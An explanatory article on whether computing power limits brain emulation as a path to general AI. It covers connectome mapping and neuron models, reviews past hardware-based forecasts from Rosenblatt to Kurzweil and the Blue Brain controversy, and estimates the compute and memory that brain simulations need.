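# Brain simulation, computing power and general AI: what limits the neuroscience route, and what connectomes offer machine learning

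## Neurons, connectomes and brain simulation: what the terms mean

Brain simulation means describing all or part of a nervous system in equations and running those equations on a computer. Neuroscientists do it mostly to test ideas about how brains work. A smaller group has seen it as a route to general AI, meaning a machine that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks a person can. They reason that the brain is a working example of such a machine, so a good enough copy would be another, and that the main thing missing is computing power. Critics answer that nobody has a description of a brain complete enough to run, because a wiring map leaves out what the cells do with the signals they receive. A more modest hope is that maps of animal brains could help engineers design better artificial networks without copying any brain.

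### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. In the standard textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues divide a typical neuron into branching dendrites that collect signals, a cell body that combines them, and a thin fibre, the axon, that carries the result to other cells. The result is a spike, a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts (mV) that lasts one or two milliseconds. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so only their number and timing carry information.

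A synapse is the junction between one neuron's axon and the next neuron. At a chemical synapse, the most common kind in vertebrates, an arriving spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a substance that crosses a tiny gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Ions flow in and shift the cell's voltage. An excitatory synapse pushes the voltage towards the level at which the cell fires its own spike, and an inhibitory synapse pushes it away. Gerstner and colleagues put the resting voltage at about −65 mV and the firing level 20 to 30 mV above that. A single excitatory input adds about 1 mV, so 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short window for the cell to fire. Some neurons also have gap junctions, which are direct electrical links.

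This picture fits mammals best. In the worm *C. elegans*, only a few neurons seem to spike, and motor neurons probably signal with smoothly varying voltages (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

### How a connectome is made

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Making one destroys the brain, because researchers must fix the tissue chemically and cut it into sections about a thousandth of the thickness of a hair. In thicker sections, each fibre would blur into those just above and below it. They then photograph each section with an electron microscope, because ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the finest fibres. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, compare the resulting stack of images to the frames of a film. Software trained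 on human-labelled examples of cell membranes traces each neuron from image to image and marks the synapses. It still joins two cells or splits one by mistake, and human proofreaders correct these errors.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that manually proofreading the map of the 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain took about 33 person-years. Software detected around 130 million synapses, but the finished map has only 54.5 million between identified neurons. Most synapses have their receiving ends on fine twigs, and most of the missing ones are on twigs that nobody has yet reattached to their parent cells. So a "complete" connectome can still lack more than half of the synapses that the software found. This loss is less serious than it sounds, because neurons in the fly usually connect through several synapses at once,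 so the map is unlikely to miss a strong connection altogether.

For a modeller, the map is a large grid of numbers. Each neuron has a row as a sender and a column as a receiver, and the entry where a row and column meet is the synapse count. If neuron A makes 12 synapses onto neuron B and B makes none in return, the entry in A's row and B's column is 12, and the entry in B's row and A's column is 0. Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections of fewer than five synapses to filter out false detections, which leaves about 2.7 million connections. The full grid has about 19 billion entries, so about one in 7,000 is nonzero. The largest is more than 2,400.

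Synapse counts don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, so a model needs that information from another source. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly brain from an earlier release of this map in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They used software to predict each neuron's neurotransmitter from the images, then multiplied the counts by −1 if the transmitter was GABA or glutamate and by +1 otherwise. These signs are partly a guess, since glutamate can excite as well as inhibit in flies.

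The grid grows quickly with the size of the animal. The neuron counts below for the worm, mouse and human, and the worm's synapse count, come from the website of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The fly's counts come from Dorkenwald and colleagues and cover only the brain. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole mouse or human brain, so both figures are estimates. The mouse figure is the website's density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre multiplied by a brain volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. It is probably inaccurate, because that density matches a sample of cortex and other regions may differ. The human figure is based on a remark by Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, that a model with 600 synapses per neuron had between a fifth and a tenth of the real number.

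| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Largest volume mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | about 20 | whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 54.5 million | about 390 | whole central nervous system (brain and nerve cord) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | roughly 210–230 billion | about 3,000 | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
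| Human | about 86 billion | roughly 260–520 trillion | 3,000–6,000 | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain |

### One neuron, step by step

To turn a connectome into something that runs, a modeller has to add a rule for what each neuron does with its input. The simplest rule in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It treats the cell membrane as a leaky store of electric charge, which fills when input arrives and drains when it stops:

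τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R I(t)

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I(t) the incoming current and R the resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ sets how fast the charge drains. Without input, the difference between V and V₀ is multiplied by e^(−t/τ) over a time t. The equation itself doesn't produce spikes, so the model records one whenever V reaches a fixed threshold, then sets V to a reset value. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the same textbook, explains that leaving out the spike's shape loses nothing if the shape carries no information.

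Shiu and colleagues' values for the fly make a convenient example. Rest and reset are at −52 mV, the threshold is at −45 mV, and their resistance and capacitance give a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Each synapse has a weight of 0.275 mV, so a connection of 12 synapses has a weight of 3.3 mV. Suppose, as the textbook does for short pulses, that an incoming spike moves the voltage all at once. (Shiu and colleagues spread each input over several milliseconds, which makes its peak a good deal lower.)

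The first incoming spike raises the neuron's voltage from −52 to −48.7 mV. Over the next 5 milliseconds, about a fifth of that rise leaks away, leaving the voltage at −49.4 mV. A second spike raises it to −46.1 mV, and another 5 milliseconds of leak lowers it to −47.4 mV. A third spike would raise it to −44.1 mV, which is past the threshold, so the neuron fires and its voltage drops back to −52 mV.

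If the same three spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart, nearly two thirds of each rise leaks away before the next spike, and the third brings the voltage only to −47.0 millivolts. At that rate, this sender would never make the neuron fire. If the spikes arrive 5 milliseconds apart but the second comes from an inhibitory neuron with 12 synapses, the voltage falls to −52.7, and the third spike raises it only to −49.3.

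A whole-brain model repeats this arithmetic for every neuron in very short time steps. Whenever a neuron fires, the program reads that neuron's row in the grid to find which other neurons receive the spike and how strongly it affects them.

More detailed models change how each neuron is modelled and can keep the same grid. The Hodgkin-Huxley model comes from experiments on the squid's giant axon that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The textbook section *Hodgkin-Huxley Model* lists the three currents they found: one of sodium ions, one of potassium ions and a small leak. The sodium and potassium channels open and close depending on the voltage, and this in turn changes the voltage. The model describes this loop with four linked equations instead of one, and they produce the spike without a threshold rule. Two neurons with different channels can then respond differently to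 the same input, unlike in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, where every neuron has identical properties.

A multi-compartment model goes further and divides the neuron into pieces, each with its own voltage. This matters for cells too large to act as one unit. A fly neuron named CT1 receives input from 5,080 other neurons and sends output to 6,399, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that the compartments of such cells may be more appropriate nodes of the connectome than the whole cells. Each refinement requires more computing and adds quantities that researchers must either measure in real tissue or guess.

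### Simulation and emulation

In everyday use, "simulation" covers any run of a brain model. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) uses the word more narrowly, to contrast it with "emulation", a term borrowed from computer science. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

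Simulation and emulation can also be defined formally. Suppose a system has a state x, a rule f that determines the next state from the current state and the input, and a function g that turns the state into output. Another system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if it gives the same output for the same input, within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f once the states have been relabelled. This strict definition would probably rule out emulating brains, since even three neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny errors then grow without limit. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which only requires an emulation's errors to stay below the brain's own noise.

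Zanichelli and colleagues use the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Emulation appeals as a route to AI because, on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, we can copy a brain without understanding it. Copying would require a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why the whole is intelligent. If this is right, general AI could arrive without a theory of intelligence. But the database has to contain every detail that matters, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an open question which details those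 are.

Their own minimum is fairly lenient. To count as a "minimal brain emulation", a model must:

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons
- take its connections from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- distinguish a variety of cell types
- use at least point neurons such as the LIF neuron
- run on the timescale of spikes.

The report defines a "whole brain" as at least 90% of the neurons, while its website sets the minimum at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Meeting the minimum makes a model a candidate but doesn't show how faithful it is. The website's list also omits plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that probably underlies learning, and neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how neurons and synapses behave, though the report grades models on both. In his own essay, Schons, one of the report's authors, argues that any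 viable emulation must include plasticity and modulatory systems such as hormones. His stricter list seems the right one for anyone who wants general AI from a brain model, since a brain that cannot learn would be a poor candidate.

### Three routes from brains to AI

Copying a brain is the most demanding of the ways neuroscience could contribute to AI, because it needs a map of the connections between neurons, the properties of the cells and the rules by which synapses change.

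A connectome-constrained network needs much less. An artificial neural network consists of simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a number, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Normally an engineer decides which units may connect. In a connectome-constrained network, the connections come from the connectome, and training fills in the values that the map does not supply. Shiu and colleagues mention one such network, for the fly, with 734 free parameters; their own untrained model has one free parameter. Researchers can use a trained network of this kind to predict what real neurons do, or to see whether it performs its task better than a conventional design.

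An engineer can also borrow one idea about how brains compute without copying their wiring, and build it in whatever form suits the machine. Schons compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than a bird's feathers and muscles.

The question of whether computing power is the limit applies mainly to copying a brain. Schons thinks it plausible that people now alive will see a human brain running on a computer, but sees the main shortage as the measurements needed to set the models' parameters, not computing power. For connectome-constrained networks, the question is how much a designer can learn from the wiring, which experiments can test. A network wired like a fly's brain might learn faster than an ordinary one. Researchers could attribute this to the fly's particular wiring only if the network also learned faster than a scrambled version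 of itself, in which every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs but has different partners.

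## The argument that computing power is the bottleneck, and the predictions made from it

If the main thing missing for general AI is a fast enough computer, people can predict when it will arrive by estimating how much computing a brain does and extending the trend in computer prices. Such predictions have been published since the 1970s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare them with what happened.

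### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical network of cells, and a computer can reproduce whatever such a network does.
2. Scientists understand the cells and synapses well enough to model them.
3. Intelligence follows from connecting enough of these parts and running them.
4. Computers are still too slow for that, and everything else the job needs is either in hand or will arrive by the time they are fast enough.

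If all four premises hold, the date depends on the hardware. None of the critics below disputes premise 1. They mostly dispute premise 2, saying the models of the parts are too crude, or premise 4, saying knowledge is scarcer than computing power.

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who did most to popularise the hardware argument, held a second version of it that does not need premise 2. He thought that once machines were fast enough, engineers would use trial and error to find programs that do the same job as brain tissue without modelling its cells.

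### The perceptron, 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron as a simplified brain. Light-sensitive points send signals over random connections to "association units", which drive a response such as "square" or "circle". The perceptron learns by changing how strongly each association unit signals. The US Navy funded the work. In 1958 the *New York Times* cited the Navy as saying that the perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", according to The Conversation's *We've been here before*.

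Rosenblatt's own claims were also large, but he was more cautious about timing. Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's magazine a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. He expected no practical applications in the immediate future and thought the next stage might take "two years or ten years". Hardware was one of several obstacles he listed. The price of an association unit had to fall to a few percent of what it was then, the theory needed extending, and the machine needed better sensors.

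He thought the machine could be smaller than a brain. He calculated that a perceptron with two sets of 100 association units, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly 85% of the time. More training would raise that to at most 88.7%, but more units would bring it closer to 100%. He also thought he could do without a connectome. He suspected nobody would ever obtain the brain's exact wiring diagram, and he was content to draw his connections from a table of random numbers.

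The laboratory first showed the finished machine, the Mark I, to the public in June 1960. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1960) describes a grid of 400 photocells feeding 512 association units. After seeing each letter of the alphabet 40 times in one typeface, the machine named all 26 without error. When the experimenters mixed in other typefaces, it was right 79% of the time. Rosenblatt told the newsletter that the machine could do only the simplest recognition tasks. The newsletter also mentions a proof that a large enough perceptron, corrected after each mistake, will eventually respond correctly to everything it has been shown. This result resembles premise 3, but it covers only patterns from the training and sets no limit on how large the perceptron might have to be.

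Rosenblatt (1962) later blamed the perceptron's poor reputation partly on the lack of rigour in his early reports and partly on the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Some of the uses he had imagined, such as reading handwriting and translating speech, are now routine, but they took decades to achieve and rely on networks vastly larger than the Mark I.

### Moravec's estimates and their moving dates

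Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared AI to early aviation. Birds proved that flight was possible, but designers with weak engines had to get everything else exactly right, whereas "with enough power anything will fly". He used human vision to estimate how much computing power AI needed. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as sharpening an edge. Multiplying these figures gives 10 billion operations a second, each on one point of the image. The PDP-10, the mainframe he used, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image, or about 6,000 points a second, which made it about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this estimate about tenfold because a program can skip parts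 of a picture, but he still put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems in general at a million. He thought engineers could close it in a decade.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned reply from the same month, filed under the initials of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser. It disputes premise 4, arguing that existing computers might be enough if programmed well, and that the ideas of the day might fail even on machines a billion times faster. It also proposes a test based on Moravec's arithmetic. If he was right about the amount of work, the old mainframe could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force vision program existed, he could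 run it slowly and show the result.

This test works well for a program that already exists, but it is less fair to researchers still looking for one. Moravec's essay was largely about that search, and argued that more computing power would let researchers try rival schemes and see which worked. An experiment that takes a day on a fast machine would take about 2,700 years on one a million times slower.

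Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives a frank account of how his numbers changed over the following decades.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Basis | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | switching operations in the brain | a million linked chips, built by an Apollo-sized project | about 10 years away |
| End of the 1970s | as before | as before | a supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | about 20 years away |
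| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | the retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | the retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date moved some 40 years later, while his estimate of the computing power needed grew a hundredfold. Much of the delay arose because he stopped expecting a government to pay for one enormous machine and started asking when an ordinary laboratory could afford the computing power.

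*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) is the best-known version of the argument, and it predicted suitable cheap machines in the 2020s. It starts from the retina, because neuroscientists know roughly what the retina computes and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina detects edges or motion in a million patches of the image ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the paper multiplies by that ratio to estimate that matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

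Moravec's figure estimates the computing power needed to run efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for the retina, but for most of the brain nobody knew what the program should compute. The figure is sometimes mistaken for the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one only 1,000 instructions a second, or one per millisecond. Even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs more than that, and Moravec himself said it was probably too little to simulate a real neuron.

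The journal published an exchange with readers. Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Whole Brain Emulation*, doubted that the retina was a fair sample, because it is a thin, highly optimised sheet and the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He roughly estimated that groups of cortical neurons send each other 10¹⁶ signals a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting signals is a poor way to measure useful computation, and that volume was the best measure available.

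Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, disputed premise 4 instead. Moravec's evidence that AI keeps pace with hardware came from areas such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition. Hanson wrote that many researchers had avoided those areas because they seemed to need too much computing, and had picked problems limited by how much knowledge a program contained. Progress in the areas Moravec chose would therefore track hardware even if progress in the rest did not. Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's view, it would make sense to dismiss most researchers and give the others supercomputers.

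Moravec built a small model to address the question. It assumes that each of 1,000 researchers has a 100 MIPS computer in year 1, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. AI then arrives in year 20. Sacking half the researchers and doubling the power of everyone else's computer brings it forward to year 19, and keeping only ten researchers brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", while granting that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. Hanson pointed out that the model then needed an estimate of how many trials the work would take. It had none, so it could not really produce a date.

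### Kurzweil's two numbers

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil considered Moravec's retina calculation alongside similar estimates for other brain regions and rounded up. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) reports that he estimated 10¹⁶ calculations a second to match what all the brain's regions do and 10¹⁹ to model the neurons themselves. He got the higher figure by counting 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and allowing 1,000 calculations for each.

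He did not think an error in these numbers mattered much. If the estimate was a thousand times too low, exponential growth in computing power would make up the difference in about eight years. That reasoning is sound for hardware, but it can't be used to estimate how long a missing piece of neuroscience might take to discover.

Kurzweil's article in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020, with the software largely following by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In its reconstruction, he expected the software on time because the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never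 measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware. It also notes that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

The hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In December 2021 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 488 petaFLOPS, about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second). That is about 50 times Kurzweil's lower figure and a twentieth of his higher one, and Rathi counts the prediction as met. But Kurzweil's prediction was for a $1,000 computer. In 2020 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card that it rated at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly 1/300 of Kurzweil's lower figure of 10¹⁶ but about a third of Moravec's 10¹⁴. These comparisons are rough because instructions and FLOPs are different units.

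The scanning forecast was much less accurate. Kurzweil expected robots the size of a blood cell to be mapping living brains from the inside by the 2020s. No such robots exist, and connectomes still come only from dead tissue.

### A cat-sized simulation and a public quarrel

IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha presented a brain simulation at a supercomputing conference on 18 November 2009. They said it approached a cat's brain in numbers of neurons and synapses. Modha had claimed a simulation on the scale of a mouse's brain in 2007. The new work won the Gordon Bell prize, but that prize is for achievements in high-performance computing, so it is weak evidence of how closely the model resembled a cat's brain.

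Within days, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the rival Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a "scam" and a "hoax" (Burt, 2009, *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*). His scientific complaint was about premise 2, because IBM had used point neurons, which have no branches or detailed ion channels. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him describing IBM's rule as "the simplest possible equation you can imagine to simulate a neuron". It also quotes Modha saying, before the announcement, that the system was not as powerful as a cat's brain in function.

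So the two men agreed about what the simulation could do, but disagreed about whether counting neurons and synapses described it fairly. Outsiders could easily miss this. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) said the dispute had cast doubt on brain simulation as a whole.

Markram was right that a model with a cat's cell count is still far from simulating a cat's brain, but it is less clear whether the simple neurons were the main fault. Shiu and colleagues later used equally simple neurons in a fly model that still predicted how parts of the feeding and grooming circuits behave. They had the fly's wiring, but nobody has mapped a cat's cortex synapse by synapse, so even a cat model with far more elaborate neurons would have lacked the real wiring.

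### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram had made his own forecast in a lecture earlier in 2009, promising a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. The promise spread around the world, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Another Scientific American piece quotes him as saying that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that "we can do it in 10 years". He accepted that bigger computers would be able to simulate a human brain, provided that the model neurons had enough biological detail.

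Blue Brain started in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took over related goals and was to receive roughly €1 billion over a decade (Schons 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project, and hundreds more signed afterwards. The project's leaders had just cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the core of the plan. The signatories said the project was too narrow and badly governed, and threatened to boycott it. Some, including Peter Dayan of University College London, argued that a large-scale simulation was premature because neuroscientists did not yet know enough to build one. In effect, they rejected premise 2. In 2015 a mediation committee agreed with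 much of the criticism. The project changed its leadership and put more of its effort into shared tools.

The ten years in Markram's prediction ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain. According to Schons, Blue Brain's largest published rat model has 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain, and a human brain has about 20,000 times as many as the model. The model's wiring is partly guesswork because nobody has mapped more than about a cubic millimetre of rodent brain.

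Both projects produced resources that other researchers use. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, although several of its original goals proved harder than expected. The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, well below the headline figure. It left behind EBRAINS, an online service with datasets, simulation software and a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain's regions. These resources may well be more useful to neuroscientists than an unverifiable simulation would have been, but they fall far short of the promise that made the project famous.

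### Late hardware, or hardware that was not enough

People who think computing power is the bottleneck can explain a missed prediction by saying that the computers came late, and for the early forecasts this is largely true. Moravec recalls that AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS until around 1990, a millionth of what he first estimated was needed. By the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second, but roboticists could not use them, so nobody could have tested his claim on the machines he had.

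That explanation gets harder to sustain as machines improve. Fugaku is about 5,000 times faster than Moravec's final estimate for a whole brain, yet nobody has produced a mind by running a brain model on it or any other supercomputer. Someone who insists on Kurzweil's 10¹⁹ could still have said in 2021 that the hardware was 20 times too slow. But the test from 1976 applies here too. A complete model on such a machine would still run, taking 20 minutes to simulate each minute of brain activity, and nobody has run one. Nor does a lack of computing power explain the results for small animals. Schons reports that a laptop can comfortably run an insect-sized brain, yet the behaviour of simulated worms, with some 300 neurons, is still limited and often inaccurate.

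The other version of Moravec's argument, in which engineers find their own programs by trial and error, has held up much better. Schons notes that language models now surpass people at many cognitive tasks and improve as their makers scale up training. The computers of 1976 or 1998 could not have handled training on that scale, however well they were programmed, so Moravec was right that computing power did much to determine how fast AI progressed. This doesn't support his figure of 10¹⁴, because the developers of these models didn't need to know how much computing a brain does.

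## How much computing power and memory a brain model needs

Moravec and Kurzweil each summarized the brain's computing needs in one or two figures. A specific model allows a more exact estimate, because its equations determine how much arithmetic each neuron and synapse needs, and the total comes from multiplying those amounts by the number of neurons and synapses. But neuroscientists don't know how detailed the model has to be, and the level of detail changes the estimate far more than any error in counting neurons.

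### Counting the operations

The cost of the neurons is:

number of neurons × operations per neuron per simulated second

To update a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, a program subtracts the resting voltage, multiplies the difference by a leak constant, adds the input, adds the result to the old voltage and compares the new voltage with the threshold. That makes five operations. A program that does this once a millisecond performs 5 operations per millisecond, and one that does it every 0.1 milliseconds performs 50. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar range, 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, which is 4,000 to 40,000 per second. For a human brain:

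86 billion × 4,000 to 40,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is the speed at which the model keeps up with a living brain.

A program can handle the synapses in two ways. An event-driven program leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives, so the synapses cost:

number of synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

A time-driven program updates every synapse at every time step, whether or not anything has happened there:

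(number of synapses ÷ time step) × operations per update

Suppose a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, and each spike or update takes one operation. (The earlier estimate of 260 to 520 trillion synapses would raise the results three- to fivefold.) Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considers an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second most plausible, lower than many earlier estimates assumed. At one spike per second, event-driven synapses need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and add little to the computation the neurons need. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, time-driven synapses need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, because the program updates each synapse 10,000 times for every spike that passes through it. The neurons then make up less than 1% of the total.

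| | Fly brain | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF neurons (FLOP/s) | 6 × 10⁸ to 6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Synapses, event-driven, at one spike per second (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses, time-driven, every 0.1 ms (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Memory at 4 to 8 bytes per synapse | 0.2 to 0.4 gigabytes | 0.9 to 1.8 terabytes | 400 to 800 terabytes |

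The choice of scheme hardly matters for the fly, because even the time-driven scheme needs only about 2% of the rated speed of the $699 graphics card from 2020. Simulating the human brain takes either a small part of a leading supercomputer or most of one, depending on the scheme.

Event-driven programs must keep a queue of future spikes, however, and in a dense network with a lot of firing, managing the queue can use up much of the computation they save. They also suit LIF neurons better than Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Between inputs, an LIF neuron's voltage follows a simple curve, so the program can directly calculate its value when the next spike arrives. This is much harder for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons because their ion channels change continuously.

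Sandberg and Bostrom judged the two schemes about equally fast because they were comparing ways of updating neurons, so their judgment doesn't contradict the table. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each carries one spike per second, an input arrives every 0.1 milliseconds on average, and updating the neuron at every input is as much work as updating it at every time step. The big saving comes from not updating idle synapses, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate cuts the total work by a couple of orders of magnitude or more.

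### What extra detail costs

An LIF neuron needs nearly the least computation of any model that still produces spikes. A 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, lists 5 operations per millisecond for LIF and 1,200 for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Izhikevich's own model uses two equations that imitate the spiking without describing the ion channels. It needs 13 operations per millisecond and reproduces 21 of the biological features on his list, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley and 3 for LIF. However, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, his model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when the modeller wants more accurate results.

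Simulating the human brain's neurons as single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into compartments multiplies that by roughly the number of compartments. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, argues that a convincing insect model will need this kind of detail, including realistic processing in the dendrites. Simulating every fly neuron with 100 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would still take only about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly half the rated speed of the same graphics card. Sandberg and Bostrom already thought in 2008 that modest computer clusters could run compartment models of many invertebrate brains.

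Sandberg and Bostrom listed levels of detail for simulating the human brain, from groups of neurons down to single molecules. They estimated the computing power needed at each level by multiplying the number of things to track, the operations each one needs per time step, and the number of time steps per second. They also estimated when $1 million would buy a fast enough computer, using an optimistic trend from supercomputers and a cautious one from ordinary computers.

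| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year $1 million buys the speed (optimistic / cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 / 2023 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 / 2042 |
| Compartments with ion channels | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 / 2068 |
| Small molecules involved in metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 / 2087 |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 / 2119 |
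| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 / 2201 |

The range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s that people quote for emulating a human brain omits the last row of the table. The processing required grows much faster than the memory down the table, partly because more detailed models also need shorter time steps. For instance, ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that tracks them can't use steps much longer than that.

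The figures are rough even for estimates of this kind. Carlsmith (2020) points out in the full version of his report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, that the inputs for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed result. An appendix to the 2008 work also gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with 10,000 compartments each, but this treats 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second. The corrected figure is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

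Sandberg and Bostrom's optimistic estimate was that by 2019 a million dollars might buy the roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needed to simulate a brain at the level of spiking neurons. It bought about a hundredth of that, going by Carlsmith's 2020 figures for a leading graphics processor, Nvidia's V100, which cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This hundredfold error is small compared with the uncertainty about how much detail a simulation needs. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, and simulating metabolism would take ten million times as much computing power as simulating spiking neurons. People who attend such workshops probably lean towards thinking emulation is feasible.

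Zanichelli and colleagues work out two examples rather than predict the right level of detail. Their simpler model has LIF neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. Their "moderately complex" model has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments. Simulating these neurons for a human brain would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, not counting synapses. The synapses in this model also weaken with repeated use, as each draws on a store of resources that runs down and then recovers. They conclude that one modern graphics processor could simulate the worm or the fly, and a fairly small cluster could simulate the mouse. The human brain would need a cluster on the scale of xAI's 100,000-processor cluster, which can in theory perform more than 10²⁰ low-precision FLOP/s.

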